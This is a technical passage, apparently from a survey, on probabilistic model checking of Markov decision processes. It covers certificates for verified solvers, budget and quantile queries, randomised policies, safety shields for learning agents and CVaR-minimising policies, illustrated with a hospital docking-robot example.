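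Even a sound method can have an unsound implementation. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler et al., 2025) reports that the published pseudocode of sound value iteration contains an omission that shows up on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. It also reports that interval iteration for expected rewards in mcsta, another model checker, fails to converge on some inputs.

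Kohlen and colleagues proved an implementation of interval iteration for reachability probabilities correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The proof extends down to low-level code with controlled rounding. On 49 benchmark instances with between 1 million and 100 million states, the verified code was about as fast as mcsta's unverified versions, and it always reached the requested precision. They proved that the bounds are valid in floating-point arithmetic, but they proved convergence only for exact real numbers. The parser and the code that merges end components are unverified, so an error in either could still give a wrong answer.

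### Certificates

It is less demanding to check each of the solver's answers than to verify the solver itself. With each answer, the solver supplies a certificate, extra data that makes the answer easy to confirm. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops such certificates for all finite MDPs.

For an upper bound on a hazard probability, the certificate is a list with one value per state, and the checker performs a single step of value iteration on it. If no value goes up, all of them are upper bounds. This is the test from optimistic value iteration, but with exact fractions. For the machine it works as follows:

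| Claim about the hazard probability | Value after one step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0.495 | 0.495001 | rejected |
| at most 0.501 | 0.5009998 | accepted |
| at least 0.499 | 0.4990002 | accepted, with a distance of 1 |

A lower bound must not go down in the step, but a false bound can also meet this condition. Someone could claim a hazard probability of 1 for every state, including the one where the machine has shut down safely. That state only leads back to itself, so its value would stay at 1 and the claim would pass. The certificate therefore also gives each state a distance to the hazard, and only states at a finite distance may have a positive value. The safe state can't reach the hazard, so its distance is infinite and the checker rejects the claim.

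Checking distances also catches the error with the free *wait* action. To certify an expected cost of 0 at *stuck*, the solver would have to give a finite distance to *docked* using only actions consistent with that cost. *Wait* is the only such action, and it never leads to *docked*. With the correct value of 20, *retry* is consistent too, and the distance is 1. The checker doesn't have to find or merge end components itself.

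Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested exact policy iteration and seven variants of interval iteration. With ordinary rounding, interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, because tiny errors made some values move in the wrong direction. Controlled rounding and smoothing, which mixes a fraction of the old value into each new one, both helped, and the best variant combined them.

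Exact policy iteration and this variant together solved and certified 396 of 447 instances, with a relative gap of at most one in a million between the bounds. (The paper describes two benchmark sets, of 366 and 71 instances, which add up to 437 rather than 447.) Each method solved many instances that the other could not within 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. Policy iteration with exact fractions was practical on much of this collection, although Hartmanns and Kaminski had described exact methods as limited to relatively small models.

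Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as an ordinary run with policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. It usually finished within a minute for models of up to 100,000 states, and usually timed out above 10 million. First Orchard has only 22,500 states, but the contract-signing model has 9.6 million, which is close to the size above which certification usually timed out.

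Chatterjee and colleagues verified the separate checker in Isabelle/HOL. It took a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds on models with up to a million. It spent much of that time reading the files. Certificates also helped the researchers find bugs in their own additions to Storm. However, certificates cannot reveal a mistake in the translation from the PRISM description to the MDP, because the checker receives the finished MDP.

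These certificates cover expected costs and the probability of reaching given states. They also apply to a budget requirement if the model's states include the cost so far, because exceeding the budget then means reaching one of a set of states. They do not directly cover CVaR or the errors from storing cost distributions approximately.

### Settings in PRISM and Storm

The manual for PRISM 4.11 lists these options for MDPs:

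| Setting | Default? | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| value iteration, relative change below 10⁻⁶ | yes | no bound on the error |
| `-absolute` | no | the same, with absolute changes |
| `-intervaliter` | no | bounds from both sides, apart from rounding |
| `-exact` | no | exact result, for relatively small models |

PRISM also reports an error if an iteration has not converged after 10,000 steps. On the slow machine, written as an MDP, the value is only 0.432 at that point, so PRISM would report an error instead of a wrong answer. A user who raised the limit would get about 0.4975 with the default relative threshold, or 0.495 with `-absolute`. With the relative threshold, PRISM would correctly report that the requirement of 0.497 fails, but wrongly report that a requirement of 0.498 holds.

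Storm also uses a variant of value iteration for MDPs by default. Its command line has had the switches `--sound`, for methods with guaranteed precision, and `--exact`, for rational arithmetic. Defaults can change between releases, so a reported figure should come with the version and the full command.

### What to ask of a reported figure

- Which method produced it, and did the threshold limit the error or only the last change?
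- Is it a lower bound, an upper bound or a midpoint? To show that a hazard probability or a cost stays within a limit, the upper bound has to be within it.
- How wide is the interval compared with the distance to the limit? An interval from 0.0098 to 0.0102 cannot settle a limit of 0.01.
- Does the model contain loops without cost, and how did the tool treat them?
- Did the tool round in a safe direction or use exact fractions?
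- Is there a certificate, and did a separate program check it against the same MDP?

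## Finding policies that keep the probability of overspending below a bound

Once the state includes the cost so far, the solvers and certificates of the last section can answer budget questions too.

### Adding the cost to the state

As in the forward algorithm, each state of the unfolded model is a pair (s, c) of an original state s and the cost c so far. The unfolded model is still an MDP because no policy has been fixed. All pairs whose cost exceeds the budget are merged into a single state, *over*. An ordinary MDP solver can then find the lowest or highest probability of reaching *over*.

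With a budget of 36, the docking robot can be stuck at a cost of 4, 14, 24 or 34. Working back from the highest cost gives these probabilities of overspending:

| Stuck at cost | Retry, then choose the safest actions | Tow | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

For instance, if the robot has already accumulated a cost of 24, a tow would bring the total to 46, while a retry has a 0.5 probability of docking the robot at a total of 34. At *start*, this gives the bounds from the first section, 0 and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

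The tool recovers the policy by taking the action with the lowest value in each pair. At 14 this is the tow. At 4 both actions have the value 0, so the solver may return policy B or policy C. The policy is memoryless on the pairs, but on the original model it uses the running total as memory. An optimal policy for a single budget needs only the state and the cost so far, and it doesn't need to randomise.

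If the model contains a free action such as *wait*, minimising the probability of *over* can produce a policy that makes the robot wait forever, because it then never overspends. Maximising the probability of docking within the budget avoids this.

### One cost level at a time

Unfolding can multiply the number of states by the budget. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe three methods that avoid this. They rely on the fact that the values for one remaining budget depend only on those for smaller budgets. Let v_r be the highest probability that the stuck robot docks at a further cost of at most r. For r ≥ 10,

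v_r = max( 0.5 + 0.5 · v_(r−10), t_r )

where t_r is 1 if r is at least 22, enough for a tow, and 0 otherwise. So v_r is 0 below 10, 0.5 from 10, 0.75 from 20 and 1 from 22.

The first method replaces an action that costs r with a chain of r steps that cost 1 each. Each level then depends only on the level before it, so the tool can overwrite older values. Zero-cost steps stay within a level, where ordinary value iteration handles them, with the stopping problem described in the last section. The other two methods first rebuild the model so that every step costs exactly 1. One enumerates the policies between two cost steps, and the other eliminates the states in between.

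| Protocol | States | Unfolded states | Budget | Level by level | With states eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff, 7 hosts | 206,000 | 44.7 million | 229 | 6 s | 2 s |
| Shared channel (CSMA) | 96,000 | 191 million | 3,695 | 23 s | 4 s |
| Consensus, 6 processes | 1.2 million | over 30 minutes | 2,175 | 1,383 s | 305 s |
| Retransmission, 64 frames | 1.3 million | over 30 minutes | 630 | 50 s | out of memory |

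Elimination is usually faster, but it can add so many transitions that the model no longer fits into 16 GB.

All three methods also return the best probability for every smaller budget, without extra computation. A single policy that uses only the state and the cost so far does not always attain all of these probabilities, although Hahn and Hartmanns write that one policy does. For the docking robot, the highest probability of docking is 0.9 for a budget of 4 and 1 for a budget of 7. The first value requires *short* and the second requires *long*, so no policy achieves both. The curve of best probabilities is an upper bound on what any policy can achieve at each budget, and reading it as the cost distribution of one policy would overstate how well the robot can perform.

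Storm solves budget questions in a similar way. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), it makes a series of calls on the small model and can handle several costs at once, such as time and energy. Each level is then a combination of remaining budgets, so 36 minutes and 50 units of energy give 37 × 51 = 1,887 levels, and each further cost multiplies the number again. *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (2020) proposes plots that show decision makers the results for all these combinations.

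### The smallest budget that works

Designers who can still change the budget may prefer to fix the probability and compute the quantile, which is the smallest budget met with at least that probability. In an MDP, the quantile depends on whether *some* policy or *every* policy must meet the budget. For the docking robot and a probability of 0.99, it is 7 if some policy must meet the budget, which policy D does, and 56 if every policy must. At a budget of 55, a robot that retries three times before calling a tow overspends with probability 0.0125. At 56, the highest probability of overspending under any policy is 0.00625.

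Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, compute such quantiles by going through the budgets in increasing order until the probability passes the required p. Each step solves a linear program with a variable for every state and cost level. The difficulty is knowing when to give up, since there may be no budget that works. The algorithm therefore first computes q, the probability of reaching the goal at any cost. If q is greater than p, the quantile is at most

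k · n · c · mⁿ

where n is the number of states before the goal, c the largest cost, m the largest denominator of a transition probability, and k a factor that grows slowly as p approaches q. Ummels and Baier attach costs to states, so the docking robot needs an extra state for each of its four actions, which makes n = 6. For p = 0.99, the bound is 5 × 6 × 22 × 10⁶ = 660 million, although the search for some policy would stop at 7.

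Because n is an exponent, the algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. It also leaves open the case where every policy has to reach the goal within the budget with probability at least p, and p is exactly the lowest probability of ever reaching it. Ummels and Baier found no general bound for this case, and in their example the quantile grows without limit as one transition probability approaches 1. They also left open whether a faster algorithm exists for the other cases.

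Quantiles at probability 1 are much easier to compute. A method similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds them in polynomial time. The docking robot has a policy that guarantees docking within a budget of 7, but no finite budget guarantees docking under every policy, because under policy A the robot can always fail once more.

Ummels and Baier give a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for Markov chains, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and the value of the largest cost, not the number of digits in that cost. This bound seems to treat each arithmetic operation as one step, which ignores the extra time needed as exact fractions grow longer. The algorithm uses the repeated doubling and binary search described earlier. Doubling fails for MDPs because the best action in the second half of a run depends on the cost of the first half. When the numbers are written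 in binary, the problem is NP-hard even for Markov chains.

### The cheapest policy that meets the requirement

Designers may want the lowest expected cost among all policies that exceed 36 with probability at most 0.01. Bouyer, González and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-weighted Markov Decision Processes with Reachability Objectives*, study this kind of combination. For the docking robot, the answer depends on which policies the designers allow:

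| Allowed policies | Best choice after *short* | Expected cost | P(X > 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| memoryless, deterministic | always tow (C) | 6.2 | 0 |
| with memory, deterministic | retry once, then tow (B) | 6.1 | 0 |
| memoryless, randomised | retry with probability 0.825, else tow | 6.06 | 0.01 |
| with memory, randomised | retry once, then tow with probability 0.2, else retry until docked | 6.02 | 0.01 |

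The last policy follows B with probability 0.2 and A with probability 0.8. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 6.1 + 0.8 × 6.0 = 6.02, and its cost exceeds 36 with probability 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.01. Policy A alone violates the 0.01 bound, while B never exceeds 36 but has a higher expected cost. The mixture meets the bound exactly and has a lower expected cost than B.

Randomising between policies is useful only because of the limit on the probability of overspending, since a mixture's expected cost is never lower than that of the best policy in it. The policy with the lowest expected cost may violate the limit if used on every run, but a mixture that uses it on only some runs may still satisfy the limit.

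A linear program on the unfolded model finds the mixture. Here *over* can't be a single state, because the robot still incurs costs getting home after it has overspent. The program's variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each pair. For every pair, the flow in must equal the flow out, and one more constraint limits the flow into states over the budget to 0.01. In the solution for the docking robot, the flow into (*stuck*, 14) is 0.05, of which 0.04 goes to *retry* and 0.01 to *tow*, so the policy calls a tow there with probability 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. With one added limit, there is always an optimal solution that randomises in at most one pair.

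### Objections to a policy that tosses a coin

A safety reviewer could object to this policy even though it meets the requirement. After one failed retry, the robot has spent 14, and a tow would certainly get it home at 36. Four times out of five, it declines the tow and accepts a 25 percent chance of ruining the blood sample. If the sample spoils, anyone reading the log will see that the robot could have called a tow and rejected it at random. It would be hard to justify this to the hospital by pointing out that other robots called a tow in the same situation.

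The safety argument also depends on the random numbers. If the software starts from the same seed on every trip, the robot may retry every time, which is policy A and fails the requirement. Flipping the coin saves only 0.08 per docking compared with B. Someone who runs ten thousand dockings might still want to save the 800, and can reply to the reviewer that the requirement allows one late arrival in a hundred. The reviewer's objection is then to the requirement, which limits the risk calculated at the start of a run but not the risk in each later situation.

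Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) look for deterministic policies with bounded memory in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, because these are easy to use and implement. Ruling out randomisation does not necessarily make the search easier. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) report in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* that finding a memoryless deterministic policy for a PCTL formula is NP-complete. When policies may use memory and randomisation, a linear program can find one in polynomial time that meets several hazard limits at once.

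The logic used by Ohlmann and colleagues, a fragment of PCTL, can also express the reviewer's complaint, because it allows one probability limit inside another. On the unfolded model, a designer could demand that with probability at least 0.99 the robot never reaches a state where its chance of staying within the budget of 36 is below 0.9. Policy B meets this requirement, but the policy with the coin does not, because it reaches (*stuck*, 14) with probability 0.05 and has only a 0.8 chance of staying within the budget from there. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy if some policy satisfies the formula with slightly stricter limits.

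### Several requirements at once

A percentile query sets several limits of the form P(X ≤ b) ≥ p, possibly for different costs. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) extends earlier work on a single limit to these queries. Suppose the docking robot must dock within 4 in at least 40 percent of runs and within 7 in at least 95 percent. A policy that always starts with *short* fails the second limit because it docks within 7 in only 90 percent of runs, and one that always starts with *long* fails the first. A robot that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin meets both limits, docking within 4 in 45 percent of runs and within 7 in 95 percent.

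If the designers have not settled on the limits, a tool can compute the Pareto curve, the set of combinations where no quantity can improve without another getting worse. For the docking robot, this curve is a straight line from B, with overspending probability 0 and expected cost 6.1, to A, with overspending probability 0.0125 and expected cost 6.0. Allowing an extra 0.001 in overspending probability lowers the expected cost by 0.008.

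The slope of the line is 8, the penalty at which the preference between A and B switched in the first section. At any other penalty, one end of the line is best. At 8, all mixtures are equally good, so no penalty makes the policy with an expected cost of 6.02 the only optimal one.

Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026) write in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that methods for approximating Pareto curves are limited to two or three dimensions. They consider missions that can fail in more ways than that, such as a collision, a fall or a loss of communication, and the limits on the failure probabilities have to hold under every policy. Their approach, which builds on work by Watanabe and Unno, starts with a set that contains all achievable failure probabilities and shrinks it without computing the achievable set exactly. Each step uses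 a model checker to find the highest value of a weighted sum of the probabilities. Once the remaining set lies inside the permitted region, every policy is safe.

In the paper's example, one action causes two kinds of failure with probability 0.005 each, and another causes them with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001. The probability that two independent runs end in the same kind of failure must be at most θ, so the failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ must satisfy p₁² + p₂² ≤ θ. If θ is 0.0001, one query is enough, because it shows that p₁ + p₂ is at most 0.01, so the sum of the squares is at most 0.01² = 0.0001. With a lower θ, the tool may need more queries. Each query requires a full analysis of the model, so the paper concentrates on choosing good weights.

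### Shields for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning produces many policies during training, and most of them are never checked. A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against a model of the environment and replaces the action if it is too dangerous. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent works.

The classical shield permits only actions that leave the lowest achievable hazard probability unchanged. On the docking robot's unfolded model, it lets the robot retry when the accumulated cost is 4 but requires a tow when it is 14. An agent following policy A would therefore behave like policy B.

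If the hazard must never happen, the classical shield is safe and maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with a safe policy. If the hazard is allowed with a probability up to some limit, such as 0.01, the shield is still safe, but it blocks many policies that meet the limit, including the one with the coin. An older alternative, the δ-shield, allows an action unless it raises the risk by more than a set factor. These allowed increases can add up, so the δ-shield does not guarantee any bound on the total risk.

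Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for probability limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive on every MDP. Their proof needs only five states. Suppose a robot goes to the east or the west wing of a building with probability 0.5 each, and each wing has a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash must be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one wing is safe, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is in the east and proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the west. A shield that permits both shortcuts is therefore unsafe, and one that blocks either shortcut interferes with a safe policy.

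Heck and colleagues define two shields. The optimistic shield calculates the risk as if the agent made the safest choices on all paths other than the current one. It never blocks a safe policy, but it would permit both shortcuts. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices on those other paths, so it is always safe but can block safe policies.

The docking robot shows how far apart they can be. When it is stuck at a cost of 14, the shields permit it to retry with these probabilities:

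| Shield | Highest permitted probability of a retry |
|---|---|
| classical | 0 |
| pessimistic | 0.4 |
| optimistic | 0.8 |

The pessimistic figure is lower because the robot might make a bad choice after another failure, such as calling a tow at 24, which is certain to exceed the budget. The optimistic shield happens to be safe for this robot because all the risky decisions lie on one path. Both shields need the agent's probabilities for its actions, not just the action it drew.

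A saturated shield is safe and can't permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the building with two wings, one such shield permits the eastern shortcut and blocks the western one, and another does the reverse. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no algorithm that constructs one directly, so they approach one step by step. They start with the classical shield and go through a log of situations and proposed actions, permitting each action in its situation if the worst policy the shield would then allow is still safe. The order matters because permitting an unimportant action early can use up the allowed risk needed to permit a later one.

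The shield can also learn while the agent is in use, as long as it changes only between runs. If it could change during a run, it might allow the eastern shortcut when the robot is in the east and the western one when the robot is in the west. Either shield would be safe if kept for the whole run, but choosing between them based on the robot's location would make it crash every time.

The researchers tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The percentages below are the shares of actions that the shield permitted for agents that maximised their reward without regard to safety, with a hazard limit of 0.2.

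| Task | Hazard, no shield | Classical | δ-shield (additive) | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2% | 74%, hazard 0.125 | 97%, hazard 0.125 |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77% | 100%, hazard 0.479 | 91%, hazard 0.097 |
| Drone | 0.240 | 21% | 100%, hazard 0.240 | 66%, hazard 0.200 |
| Larger drone task | 0.912 | 16% | 92%, hazard 0.139 | 74%, hazard 0.200 |

The δ-shield broke the limit in two of the four tasks. The shield built from a log met the limit in all four and permitted far more actions than the classical shield. The version that learned between runs did almost as well. Shields that did not use the history were often much more restrictive, though not for power management.

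The benefit was much smaller at a limit of 0.01, the limit that applies to the docking robot. For the same agents, the share of actions permitted by the shield built from a log was at most about two percentage points higher than with the classical shield. For a more cautious drone, the share rose considerably, from 55 to 83 percent.

Even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second, and none needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. But these shields only cover hazards, so enforcing a cost budget requires the unfolded model, which has many states. Their guarantees also assume that the transition probabilities are exactly right, and a later section drops this assumption.

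## Finding policies with a small conditional value-at-risk

When longer overruns do more harm, designers may want a policy with a low CVaR (the average cost of the worst 1−α share of runs) rather than a limit on the probability of an overrun. A solver can't minimize CVaR state by state, as it does expected cost, because the CVaR at a state can't be computed from its successors' CVaRs at the same level. Under policy A, for example, the worst tenth of runs from *start* are exactly those that get stuck, so the CVaR at *start* depends on the average cost of all runs from *stuck*, not just the worst tenth.

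### Turning CVaR into an expected cost

CVaR can be written as v + E[max(X − v, 0)] / (1 − α), where v is the VaR. Replacing v with any other number b never makes this expression smaller, so

CVaR_α(X) = min over b of { b + E[max(X − b, 0)] / (1 − α) }

If b rises by a small amount, the first term rises by the same amount and the second falls by P(X > b)/(1 − α) times that amount. The sum therefore falls while P(X > b) is greater than 1 − α and rises once it is smaller, so it is lowest at the VaR. For policy A at level 0.99, the sum is 34 + 0.25/0.01 = 59 at b = 34, 44 + 0.125/0.01 = 56.5 at b = 44, and 54 + 0.0625/0.01 = 60.25 at b = 54. The lowest value, 56.5, is the CVaR from the earlier sections.

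The formula helps with the search for a policy because the best policy and the best b both minimise the same expression. A tool can therefore fix b and look for the policy with the lowest expected excess over b, and then repeat this for other values of b. With b fixed, the excess is an ordinary cost that stays at zero until the run has spent b and then grows with every further unit. The solver only has to know how much of the budget is left, so it works on pairs (s, r) of a state and a remaining budget. If c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, the lowest expected excess h satisfies

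h(s, r) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · h(s′, r − c(s, a))

At the goal, h is the amount overspent, max(−r, 0). Once the budget has run out, each further unit of cost adds one unit to the overspend, so the best policy from then on minimises the expected remaining cost.

The best action can change with the remaining budget. If the docking robot is stuck and has 10 left in its budget, a tow exceeds the budget by 12. A retry is better because it succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to an expected excess of 20, for an average excess of 10. With 22 left, a tow stays within the budget and is the better choice.

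At level 0.9, the search over b gives these results for the docking robot:

| b | Lowest expected excess | Policy | b + excess / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | A | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | A | 24 |
| 6 | 1 | D | 16 |
| 7 | 0 | D | 7 |

The search can stop at 7, because the sum is never smaller than b. At level 0.9, policy D therefore has the lowest CVaR, 7, compared with 24 for A.

The lowest excesses do not depend on α, so a solver can use the same table for every level. For the docking robot, A has the lowest CVaR below level 1/3 and D has the lowest above it, while B and C never have the lowest. The designers only wanted the cost to stay within 36 in 99 percent of runs. B achieves that, but minimising CVaR at level 0.99 would select D, whose expected cost is 0.9 higher per docking. The designers would do better to look for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose CVaR at level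 0.99 is at most 36. B meets this limit, with a CVaR of exactly 36.

### Storing a distribution for every state

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues solve the larger MDP by distributional value iteration because they want the whole cost distribution of the policy they find. This method works like ordinary value iteration but stores an approximate distribution of the remaining cost for each state instead of a single number.

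The tool starts with an evenly spaced grid of budgets from 0 to a maximum cost V and pairs every state of the MDP with every budget. It subtracts each action's cost from the budget and rounds the result down to a grid value. The tool then updates all pairs repeatedly. To update a pair, it computes a distribution for each action by mixing the successors' distributions according to the transition probabilities, adding the action's cost, and fitting the result to the storage format. It keeps the action whose distribution has the lowest expected excess over the pair's budget. Once the distributions barely change, the tool compares the starting budgets and returns the policy whose distribution has the lowest CVaR.

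Rounding can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the robot's detour is closed, the level is 0.99, and the grid is 0, 13, 26, 39 and so on. From a starting budget of 26, *short* leaves 22, which would be exactly enough for a tow, but the tool rounds it down to 13. A tow now seems to exceed the budget by 9, and retrying by only 8.5 on average, so the robot retries and follows policy A. From a starting budget of 39, *short* leaves 35, which the tool rounds down to 26, and the robot calls a tow. This is policy C, which has a CVaR of 26, compared with 56.5 for A. The tool compares all starting budgets, so it returns C despite the coarse grid.

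Elsayed-Aly and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the returned policy exceeds the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the spacing of the budget grid. This CVaR therefore approaches the optimum as the grid gets finer, but the proof gives no numerical bound for a particular grid. With whole-number costs, a spacing of 1 would avoid rounding. The bound covers only the error from the budget grid, and the stored distributions add further errors.

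The categorical format, one of two storage formats, fixes a list of evenly spaced costs and stores a probability for each. The standard way to fit a distribution to this list, called projection, splits the probability of each cost between the listed costs on either side of it. If the list is 0, 10, 20 and so on, policy D's certain cost of 7 becomes 0 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.7. The mean is still 7, but the CVaR at level 0.9 rises from 7 to 10.

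The quantile format fixes the probabilities instead and stores m costs, each with probability 1/m. With m = 10, it stores policy A's distribution as nine costs of 4 and one of 14. The CVaR at level 0.9 is then 14 rather than 24, because the stored distribution omits all runs with more than one retry.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, bound the error of the quantile format for a fixed policy. If a run has at most H steps and the possible totals span a range of Δ, the CVaR is off by at most

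H · Δ / (2m · (1 − α))

They tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps, each with a payoff of 0 or 1. The actual error was several times smaller than the bound but, like the bound, grew with the square of the number of steps. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 in the average of the worst tenth of outcomes would require 24,500 stored values per state for this chain.

The choice of V also matters. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues assume that every cost has an upper limit if the costs per step are bounded and the goal is certain to be reached. Policy A is a counterexample, since it can always fail once more. The standard categorical projection moves all costs above V to V, so with V = 50 the computed CVaR of policy A at level 0.99 could be at most 50.

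### Experiments on five models

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues' 2024 experiments compared policies optimized for expected cost with policies optimized for CVaR. They used 201 costs in the categorical format and 101 budgets (51 for the energy model).

| Model | Expected cost | CVaR | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 61.9 → 85.3 | 98.0 → 92.2 | 890 → 90,000 | under 1 s → 36 s |
| Deep-sea treasure | 359.3 → 370.1 | 474.6 → 458.6 | 1,200 → 120,000 | under 1 s → 72 s |
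| Grid with obstacles | 402.7 → 402.9 | 479.2 → 478.4 | 23,000 → 2.3 million | 97 s → 15,051 s |
| Drone with operator | 123.8 → 134.9 | 168.8 → 169.1 | 17,000 → 1.7 million | 4 s → 2,366 s |
| Robot with limited energy | 184.0 → 184.6 | 382.0 → 380.9 | 26,000 → 1.3 million | 108 s → 9,384 s |

In each cell, the first figure is for the policy that minimises expected cost and the second for the one that minimises CVaR.

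The betting game shows the largest trade-off. A player starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. Each bet wins with probability 0.7, loses with probability 0.25, and otherwise hits a jackpot worth ten times the stake. The cost is 100 minus the money at the end. The policy that minimizes expected cost leaves the player with 38.1 on average, but only 2.0 in the worst runs. The policy that minimizes CVaR leaves 14.7 on average and 7.8 in the worst runs, which is more than the 5 the player would keep by never betting.

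For the drone, the approximate figures rank the two policies in the wrong order. The policy optimized for CVaR appears to have the higher CVaR, 169.1 against 168.8. Running the forward algorithm on the chain induced by each policy gives about 169.1 for this policy and 169.6 for the other. The policy optimized for CVaR is therefore better by 0.5, but its expected mission time is almost 11 units longer, which few operators would accept for so small a gain.

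Elsayed-Aly and colleagues attribute the error to the coarse spacing of the stored costs, which is 2.5 units in this model. But the standard projection preserves the mean and can only raise the CVaR, and here both were too low. More likely causes are stopping the iteration too early or runs that cost more than V.

The results for the obstacle grid and the energy model are inconclusive. On the grid, the two CVaRs differ by 0.8, but each is off by about 9 according to the forward algorithm. In the energy model, they differ by 1.1 and are off by 1.8 and 1.3. The paper doesn't give the direction of these errors. If both errors in a model are in the same direction, the policy for CVaR is still better, by less than 2 units. Only the betting game and the treasure hunt show a clear improvement.

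Most of the extra time comes from the added budgets. On a smaller version of the energy model, the run took 7.8 seconds with 11 budgets and 78.6 seconds with 101. With the quantile format and 1,000 values, it took 477 seconds with 11 budgets and 5,163 seconds with 101. More budgets generally led to a lower CVaR. Four hours for 2.3 million pairs is slow, but Elsayed-Aly and colleagues cite an earlier method that needed more than two hours for an MDP with about 3,000 states.

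### Exact methods

Meggendorfer avoids both the grid and the approximate distributions. His first method starts from a guess n for the best policy's VaR and solves a linear program on the model unfolded up to cost n. The variables are the probabilities of taking each action in each state at each cost so far. A constraint requires a share α of the runs to reach the goal within n, and the program minimises E, the expected cost beyond n. The CVaR is then n + E/(1 − α). The method tries successive values of n until n exceeds the lowest CVaR found so far. On the docking robot at level 0.9, n = 4 gives a CVaR of 24, n = 7 gives 7, and the search ends. With a small change, the program can also minimise expected cost under a CVaR limit, which suited the robot's designers better.

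The second method is a form of value iteration. For each state and budget n, it computes which pairs of values are achievable for the probability of reaching the goal within n and the expected cost beyond n. These pairs form a convex polygon, which the method builds from the successors' polygons for smaller budgets. The same polygons can be used to find the best CVaR for several levels.

For CVaR alone, the full polygons are unnecessary because the minimisation formula uses only the lowest expected excess for each budget, whatever share of the runs has reached the goal within that budget. The formula also confirms a conjecture that Meggendorfer left open, that the best policy never needs to randomise. This is because, for a fixed b, the search is an ordinary expected-cost problem on the larger MDP, and such problems have optimal policies without randomisation.

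However, the best policy may need a great deal of memory. The robot that has to get 20 coin flips right in a row to open a door takes about 4.8 million rounds in the slowest one percent of cases. Suppose it can then choose between a corridor that takes 10 steps and another that takes 1 or 17 steps with equal probability. The second corridor is faster on average, at 9 steps. If the door opens early, the run is not among the worst one percent, so the choice doesn't affect the CVaR. If it opens very late, the whole run counts and the second corridor is better. But in one particular round, the runs that open the door are on the boundary, with, say, half of them inside the worst one percent. If the robot took the second corridor, that half would be the runs that take 17 steps, so the first corridor is better in this round.

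The robot therefore has to count millions of rounds to choose correctly in one of them, even though the model has only about 40 states. Meggendorfer uses a model of this kind to prove that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the number of states. Both of his methods take exponential time in the worst case, and he suspects that no algorithm can avoid this.

His tests included models of two communication protocols and of a robot that travels to a charging station and has to stand still whenever a wandering janitor is close. Every step cost 1, and the level was 0.9.

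| Model | States | Lowest expected cost | Lowest CVaR | Linear programs | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 2 s | under 1 s |
| Janitor, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 2,373 s | 11 s |
| Janitor, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 40.8 | over 1 hour | 221 s |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167.0 | out of memory | 3 s |
| Wireless network | 87,345 | 48.0 | 62.3 | out of memory | 1 s |

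On the two protocols, value iteration took no longer than minimising the expected cost. Both were favourable cases because their worst runs were short enough for the method to stop after fewer than 200 cost levels. FireWire also has almost no risk to reduce, since its lowest CVaR is only 0.8 above its lowest expected cost. The results show that the method is feasible, but not how much safer its policies are, because they don't include the CVaR of the policy that minimises expected cost.

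### A shortcut that fails

Budgets can be large, and with fractional costs there can be a different remaining budget for almost every history. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their method starts from a second formula for CVaR, which reweights the runs:

CVaR_α(X) = max over ξ of E[ξ · X], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/(1 − α) and E[ξ] = 1

The weight ξ makes some runs more likely and others less likely, and the formula uses the weights that give the highest expected cost. For policy A at level 0.9, the largest allowed weight is 10. The average cost is 24 when all the runs that get stuck have this weight and the rest have weight 0.

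For a fixed policy, a tool can apply this formula one step at a time. It tracks the share t of worst runs to average over, which starts at 1−α. At a successor with weight w, the share becomes t · w. From *start*, *stuck* gets weight 10, so its share is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the tool averages over all runs from there. Adding the 4 for *short* to the expected 20 for the retries again gives 24.

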